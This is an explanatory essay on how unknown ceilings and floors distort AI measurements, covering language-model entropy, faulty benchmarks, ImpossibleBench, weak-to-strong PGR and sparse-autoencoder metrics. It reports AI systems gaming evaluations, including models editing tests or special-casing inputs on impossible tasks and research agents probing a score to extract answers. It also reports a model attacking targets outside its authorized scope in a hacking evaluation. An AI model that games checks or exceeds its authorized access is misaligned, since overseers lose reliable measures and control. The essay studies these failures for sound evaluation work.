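A language model's loss can only fall so far, because writers make choices that nobody can foresee. A sentence that starts "I really like" could continue with "music" or "cheese". The *entropy* of a kind of text, which is the irreducible error of language modeling, is the lowest average loss that any predictor could have on it. A model's *reducible loss* is its average loss minus the entropy.

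Suppose a new model's loss is 1.9 and its predecessor's was 2.0. The share of the reducible loss that has gone depends on an entropy that nobody knows:

| Entropy of the text | Old reducible loss | Share removed by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | a fifth |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | a third |
| 1.85 | 0.15 | two thirds |

The first row gives the result when the calculation leaves out the entropy. Chi and colleagues' 30% figure for their language-model task also leaves it out, so the true share must be higher.

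Superforecasters provide a useful reference for forecasting, but people can't provide one for the entropy of English text. Shannon had a person guess the next letter of English texts and estimated in 1951 that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which is a wide range, and language models now predict text better than people do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) also rejects an earlier estimate that people have a perplexity of 12, because that estimate came from extending a curve far beyond the data. A model's loss on new text gives an upper bound on the entropy, but the entropy could be much lower.

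### A fitted limit

Another way to estimate the entropy is to train many models and see where the loss would level off. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The last two terms shrink toward zero as the model and its training data grow. Only the 1.69 would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, so it is the estimate of the entropy.

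DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. But Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, fitted the same formula again and got a limit of 1.82. Their fit puts Chinchilla's reducible loss at about 0.16. Lowering the loss by 0.05 would therefore remove a fifth of the reducible loss under the first fit and nearly a third under the second.

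Two fits to nearly the same data disagree by about a third on how much further the loss could fall. Both limits hold only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model tested and no other kind of model would level off lower. A limit fitted to one collection of text also does not apply to another. On the computer code that OpenAI uses for its own measurements, GPT-4o's loss is about 0.90, far below either limit, because code is more predictable than most writing and the models divide it into different tokens.

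### The 2026 proposal to limit loss

That measurement became public in late 2026, during a debate about safety. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under this proposal, labs would agree on limits and wait to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor AI. The losses are for *base models*, which have been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where models learn to predict text, but not the later stages.

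*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same code, which came from OpenAI's codebase and wasn't in their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure compares two slopes, so it doesn't depend on the entropy, but any statement about how close the models are to the limit does. As a rough illustration, suppose the loss was 0.90 in February and then fell by 0.12, the amount it would fall in nine months at the faster rate.

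| Entropy of the code | Share of the reducible loss removed | Time to reach the limit at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 20% | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1.8 years |
| 0.7 | 60% | 6 months |

In practice, progress would probably slow before the limit. But the same data could come from a field with years of such progress left or from one with almost none.

None of the main contributions to the debate fills in the first column. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" as one of four challenges for the proposal. The floor is the lowest possible loss, which is the ceiling on performance. METR's main finding doesn't require an estimate of the floor, and Anthropic's objections concern other things.

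Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised those objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written news item, the other two are that a lab can change its measured loss through its choice of training methods and test format, and that a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

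The evidence for the first drawback is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the gain largely to reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, at about 0.876 compared with 0.902, yet it scores only 137 on the index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading labs. Still, a model at the entropy limit would predict text as well as possible and could keep improving at other things.

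Larsen and colleagues illustrate the second drawback with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Even honest labs can report different losses for equally good predictions if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 on the same text, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI's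 test data are a small sample. That change can't explain the acceleration in 2026, though, because it happened about two years earlier.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, and don't think the unknown limit matters much. They want labs to slow down now, and a rule against training models with a lower loss than today's requires knowing only today's loss. The entropy would matter for a rule that let labs go, say, half of the remaining way to it. With the rough figures in the table, labs starting from a loss of 0.78 would have to stop at 0.54 if the entropy is 0.3, but at 0.74 if it is 0.7.

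## Saturated benchmarks and faulty answer keys

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a text. A test with right and wrong answers has a clearer ceiling, but mistakes in the answer key or tasks with no solution can put it well below 100%. When the best scores on a benchmark stop rising, the cause may therefore be the models or the test. Scores can look equally flat on a chart in four different states:

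| State | Invented example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved: the best systems can do every sound task | The top model scores 99%, and its rare misses are different each time | Every task yields to repeated attempts |
| Saturated: the top systems are near the ceiling and nobody can tell them apart | Five models score 95–96% on 200 questions | A longer or harder test of the same skill separates them |
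| Stagnated: the top systems are alike but far from the ceiling | Five models score 30–32% | People, or later models, do much better |
| Faulty: bad tasks keep the scores down | Five models score 79–80%, and a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong | Experts check the tasks that every model fails |

Readers can easily mistake a faulty benchmark for one on which progress has stalled. The models in the last row are close to the highest achievable score, but anyone who assumes that score is 100% will think they have stopped improving well short of it.

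### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark they compared the best model's score with the fifth-best model's, using this index:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation and close to 0 when the gap is much larger. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from an index of 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

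The standard error depends on the number of questions in a benchmark, which ranges from a few dozen to several hundred thousand. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, the researchers made the unusual choice of replacing the number of questions with its square root, so the formula treats a benchmark with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32.

This choice can change the conclusion. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. With the square root of 1,000 as the sample size, the standard error is 7.2 points, *R* is 0.28 and the index is 0.93 (very high saturation). With all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, *R* is 1.56 and the index is 0.09 (low saturation).

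When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), so the index is reasonably good for ranking benchmarks by saturation. But the finding that about half are saturated depends heavily on using the square root.

The categories also don't match the usual test of whether two models differ. That test requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, so a gap of 1.56 fails it, even though it counts as low saturation on the index. A better test would compare the models question by question, since both answered the same ones. If only the better model was right on 3% of the questions and only the weaker model on 1%, the standard error of the gap is only 0.6 points, and the 2-point lead is very unlikely to be luck.

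A more basic limitation is that the index takes the best model's score as the ceiling, so it measures how close the models are to each other, not to the maximum possible score. Two mathematics benchmarks from Epoch AI show the difference. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them. Of the five models that have attempted it, only Astra solved any.

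| Benchmark | Best score | Fifth score | Questions | Index with the square root | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 92% | 90% | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 41 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 0% | 68 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The benchmark with a top score of 97.6% has low saturation by the default index, and the one with a top score of 3% has high saturation. The Tier 4 row uses the five scores in OpenAI's announcement of Astra. Akhtar and colleagues define stagnation as a separate state and warn that a cluster of low scores doesn't mean the models have solved the task. But their index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, so the count of 29 may include some stagnated benchmarks.

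#### Age, size and secrecy

Saturation correlated mainly with a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the most consistent factors when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. After accounting for age, they found no clear link between citation counts and saturation.

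Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, but part of this result follows from the formula. More questions shrink the standard error, which raises *R* and lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same. The practical advice is still sound, because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, and advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated.

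### SWE-bench: correct code that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It solves the problem if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems for fairness.

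In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company checked whether the models or the problems were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

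Most of the flawed problems had tests that accepted only one way of writing the code. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the description covered one bug, but the tests covered three.

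The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If an honest solver fails all of them, the highest score it can get is about 84%, not 100%. The top score of 80.9% is about 97% of that maximum, so the benchmark was nearly saturated when scores stagnated.

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark, that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, casts doubt on that 97%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes that the tests required but the problem description omitted. If the leading model had also passed 31 of the flawed problems, it would have solved about 373 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%, which leaves more room for improvement than 97% does. A raw score well above 84% would also be suspect, because only about 84% of the problems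 are sound.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

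A model had already scored 80.3%, so the 30% of tasks that were broken did not cap scores at 70%. That model passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes, and perhaps more than 100, were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

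To calculate a ceiling, evaluators need to know the error rate and whether each error makes good work fail or bad work pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find errors that let bad work pass. Other researchers had found such errors earlier, and correcting for them changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

### Humanity's Last Exam: a filter that selects mistakes

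Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in 2025. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for science, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who reviewed the questions for the exam spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully.

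The developers' selection method probably made this worse. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and a model nearly always "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. OWE-Bench's difficulty test has the same weakness because it favors tasks with inflated ceilings.

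If FutureHouse is right, the ceiling for text-only chemistry and biology questions is about 71%. In a review by the exam's developers, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, which would put the ceiling for those subjects at about 82%. Neither figure necessarily applies to mathematics or history.

The difference matters now that scores are high. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the whole exam with tools, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. If 18% of all the answers were wrong, that score would be 90% of the ceiling. If the answers in the other subjects had almost no errors, the model would have much more room to improve.

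The developers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions, and its ceiling should be closer to 100%. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. That result and Fable 5.2's 74.2% come from different models and questions, so the lower score doesn't mean the refined version is harder.

### FrontierMath: from a third broken to 97.6%

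Epoch AI published FrontierMath in 2024, a set of original problems that models couldn't have seen, and added the 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. The best model at the time scored about 5%. Mathematicians had spent weeks on some of the problems, but the benchmark still contained mistakes.

Epoch AI's first corrections to FrontierMath Tier 4 were small. In January 2026 it fixed a grading error on one problem and a faulty statement in another, as recorded in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It also found that several models had been giving the right answer to a public problem whose statement contained a mistake. An answer key is worth checking when strong models keep agreeing on an answer that is graded as wrong.

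Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Mathematicians checked the flags, and Epoch AI released a second version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems across all tiers, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 accounts for 12 of the corrections and 7 of the removals.

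If a perfect mathematician would have failed all 19 of those Tier 4 problems, the old ceiling was 62%. It was probably somewhat higher, because not every error changes the answer and a model may guess what the author meant. A model that scored 60% on the old version could still have been close to perfect without anyone knowing.

The ceiling now seems to be 100%. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count toward the main score. Each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 points, so Astra's 97.6%, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, corresponds to 40 correct answers. The best evidence for the ceiling is that AI systems have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra was the first to solve the last one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems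 had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's approach was close to his own.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so other companies' results are worth checking too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 of 41), which means privileged access can't explain most of the progress since 2025.

### CORE-Bench: solved after regrading

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. An agent receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. The hardest version has 45 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it with the benchmark developers' harness, then 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

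The researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the better harness, noticed that the grader was rejecting good answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range of variation they saw. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader accepted only that number, so an agent could fail because of a tiny rounding difference. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation. The developers accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which needed a data set that was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

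Under the old grading, this agent had no way to pass nine of the 45 tasks, so its ceiling was 80% and its score of 78% was nearly the best it could have done. When the developers built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%. Agents that weak would fail the badly graded tasks even with correct grading, so the developers hadn't spotted the errors.

The same is true of errors in the agent's favor. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used language models and manual checks to review records of the agents' work, and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some cases, the answer was in a file that came with the code, so an agent could read it without reproducing anything. The 95% was therefore weaker evidence of skill than it had seemed.

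Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%, so the benchmark was still saturated even without the shortcuts. A perfect score on 39 tasks is consistent with a true success rate as low as 91%.

### Tasks with no solution

A task that nobody can solve has a ceiling of zero, and evaluators who don't realize this will mistake every failure on it for a lack of ability. This problem arose in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and an agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, this is possible for up to five pairs but impossible for six or more.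 The researchers included puzzles with six or more pairs and scored the models at zero on them.

Critics were right to object, since a model that correctly said a puzzle was unsolvable would have gotten no credit. But the mistake doesn't overturn the paper's finding for this puzzle, because the models had already begun to fail on the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves. The unsolvable puzzles extended the flat part of the curve but didn't cause the drop.

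*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes ordinary coding problems impossible on purpose by changing the tests to contradict the description. For example, a description might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A model that follows the description fails the test. To pass, it has to do something like edit the test or write a special case for that input.

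When tasks are impossible, the highest honest score is zero, so the pass rate measures cheating. GPT-5 passed about three quarters of one set of impossible tasks, which would look like an excellent score on a normal benchmark. GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible SWE-bench problems was also informative because the expected honest score was close to zero, but the explanation was memory rather than tampering.

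A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be honest, but it may also have been unable to cheat or have noticed that the task was a trap. The instructions also need to make clear that the description takes priority over the tests. Otherwise, a model could reasonably assume that the tests are the real requirement.

In a related evaluation, OpenAI tests whether models given difficult or impossible hacking tasks attack anything outside their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

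### Points for doing nothing

Faulty tasks can also raise the floor, the score an agent can get without doing any work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of τ-bench, where an agent acts as a customer service representative. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent should explain this and leave the booking alone. The grader mostly checks the final state of the booking, so an agent that returns an empty answer also passes.

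An agent that always returned empty answers scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. With 0% as the floor, GPT-4o seems able to handle about a third of the requests, but with 38% as the floor, its normalized score is −5%. A raw score of 69% would be only halfway between the empty-answer agent's score and a perfect score.

Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, such as shortcuts or impossible requests, and seven had flaws in their grading. The worst case was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. An agent could score 100% on it without completing any jobs, so a score is meaningless unless someone has checked how the agent got it. KernelBench overestimated the share of correct GPU kernels by 31 percentage points because its tests used too few kinds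 of input. WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, overestimated performance by 5.2% because of careless text matching.

Two of the checklist's suggestions would catch many of these errors before release. One is to write a program that solves each task when given the right answer, which proves that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct solution. The other is to investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. Running an agent that does nothing takes just as little effort and would have revealed the 38% floor on τ-bench in an afternoon.

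### What evaluators do next

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by replacing the benchmark with a harder one, but the replacements soon saturate too. Frontier models took eight months to reach 80% on SWE-Bench Pro and went from below 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within a year.

Benchmarks made of unsolved problems take longer to saturate. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 such problems, each stated precisely in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five at a total cost of more than $220,000.

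This design's ceiling is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the problems any system could solve for $300 each. A known proof can be very long in Lean. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had yet translated. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still score zero. AI systems also translated 18 of the 68 problem statements, and Epoch AI is still looking for experts to check them.

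Another approach is to write new problems for every round so that models can't have seen them. First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten new research problems in October, and expert mathematicians graded the solutions. Wrong answers lost points, so a system that couldn't solve a problem did better to leave it unanswered. The best system solved nine, and every problem was solved by at least one system. With only ten problems, the test is already near its ceiling, but the organizers can make the next batch harder.

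Nadgir and colleagues argue for keeping saturated benchmarks and using them to measure things other than accuracy. On CORE-Bench, they asked agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Agents therefore still have plenty of room to improve at judging their own answers, even on tasks they can already do. The team also had people reproduce 20 papers with and without an agent's help. The agent cut the time by more than half. The true reduction is probably larger than the measured one, because a fifth of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

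These results help someone decide whether to use an agent. But they measure consistency, cost and usefulness rather than how difficult a task the agent can manage, so they can't replace harder tests.

METR records how long human experts take on each of its tasks and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon has no fixed maximum, but the set of tasks imposes a ceiling, because once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, the crossing point is longer than any task METR has tested.

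Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them, so its odds of success are four to one. Its horizon is the task length at which the odds are even. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, the horizon is two doublings away, at 64 hours. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 32 hours, and if they fall by only a third, it is about 170 hours. All three rates of decline fit the same success rate on the longest tasks, and only a handful of failures determine which fits best.

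In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, but warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. The lower end of that interval is more informative than the middle. Narrowing the interval would take many more long tasks, and METR would have to pay experts to spend days completing each one.

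## Ceilings built into alignment experiments

A perfect score on a test is the *task's ceiling*. The *model's ceiling* is the best score a particular model could get if it used all its abilities. A small model may never get past 40% on a hard test, however well people train or prompt it. A model's ceiling is usually unknown. Some experiments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, get around this by using a model that researchers already know can do better.

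### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a small version of this problem at OpenAI, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its score, the weak performance.
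2. The small model labeled new questions, mistakes included, and they trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers. They call its score the strong ceiling.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

This is the gap closed, with the small model as the baseline and the large model's own best score as the ceiling. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% after learning from it and 80% after learning from correct answers. The PGR is 10 / 20, or 50%. Against a perfect score of 100%, the same result closes only 25% of the gap. The 50% figure shows how well the training method worked, while the 25% figure shows how much of the task remains unsolved.

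A large model that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0, but the large models nearly always beat their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the typical PGR was about 50%. It was only about 10% for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task that matters more for alignment because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues also rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers when they differed from the teacher's. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

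The strong ceiling is the best known result, not a proven maximum. Better training could raise it, which would lower the PGR for the same student score. Burns and colleagues gave the large model extra training on the text of chatbot conversations, without labels showing which replies people preferred. This improved both the student and the model trained on correct answers, which sets the ceiling. They therefore measured the student against the new, higher ceiling, and its PGR still rose by 10–20%. Keeping the old ceiling would have exaggerated the gain. For example, if the weak score is 60% and the student scores 66%, the PGR is 30% with a ceiling of 80% but 25% with a ceiling of 84%.

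PGR becomes unstable when the weak and strong models have similar scores. In each row of this invented example, the student closes half of the gap:

| Weak | Strong ceiling | Student | PGR | PGR if the student scores 1 point more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 50% | 70% |
| 79% | 80% | 79.5% | 50% | 150% |

An error of one point is common, since a score of 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The other two scores also have errors, and if the strong ceiling were measured at 79% in the last row, the formula would divide by zero. PGR is therefore very unreliable when the two models score nearly the same, unless the test is very large.

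PGR also depends on which two models the researchers pair, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used an old image classifier as the teacher and found that PGR was high when the teacher's performance was close to the student's ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in chess puzzles but the opposite in language tasks, where larger students recovered more of the gap. Researchers still use PGR, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

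### When Claude agents did the research

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents raised PGR much further than two of the company's researchers did. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, or 800 agent-hours, inventing and testing new methods. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

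The 0.23 is a baseline and not a measure of what people can do, since the two researchers were adapting existing methods and had much less time. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, see the PGR each time, and keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions. Burns and colleagues had already found that peeking at the correct answers to choose when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points on language tasks, compared with training to the end.

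Some agents used the score to work out the correct answers, by changing their prediction on one question, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR went up. On a coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. This could produce a PGR above 1, because running a program can be more reliable than the best model's judgment. The student's ceiling is lower than the task's ceiling, so a score well above 1 would be a reason to look for cheating. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

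Results on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop their methods are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues trace that failure to the method's heavy use of the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code.

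The gain didn't carry over to a much larger model. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97, but it does show that a high PGR on one pair of small models doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

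#### The same formula with the task's ceiling

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a similar formula, but its ceiling was a perfect score. Agents reduced ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception and flattery. "Headroom closed" is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method eliminates. The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success).

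The 26% is not a performance gap recovered (PGR). It is measured against zero sycophancy, which nobody has shown a model with 2 billion parameters can reach, so the method may have achieved a quarter of the possible improvement or nearly all of it. A PGR of 26% would be clearer, because its ceiling is a score the same model has already reached when trained on correct answers.

The paper also has a human baseline. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upward.

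In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviors. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent therefore achieved 90% of the released model's improvement. Unlike a perfect score, that improvement is known to be attainable by this model, but the comparison makes the agent look better than it should because the agent was optimizing for this particular audit.

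### Loss recovered

Alignment researchers also study what happens inside a model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone. To see how much information this loses, they feed the rewritten lists back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text.

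The usual measure is *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (loss with the activity deleted − loss with the rewritten activity) / (loss with the activity deleted − original loss)

The ceiling is the original model's performance, which is known exactly. The floor is the performance of the same model with the activations set to zero. This floor is very low because the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, carry nearly everything the model has computed about the text so far. Without them, the later layers have almost nothing to work with and the predictions become terrible, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison.

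Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.9 and the rewritten activity raises it to 2.0. The table shows the loss recovered with three different floors:

| Floor | Loss at the floor | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model with its activity deleted | 7.5 | 98% |
| A very simple text predictor | 4.0 | 95% |
| A small language model | 2.5 | 83% |

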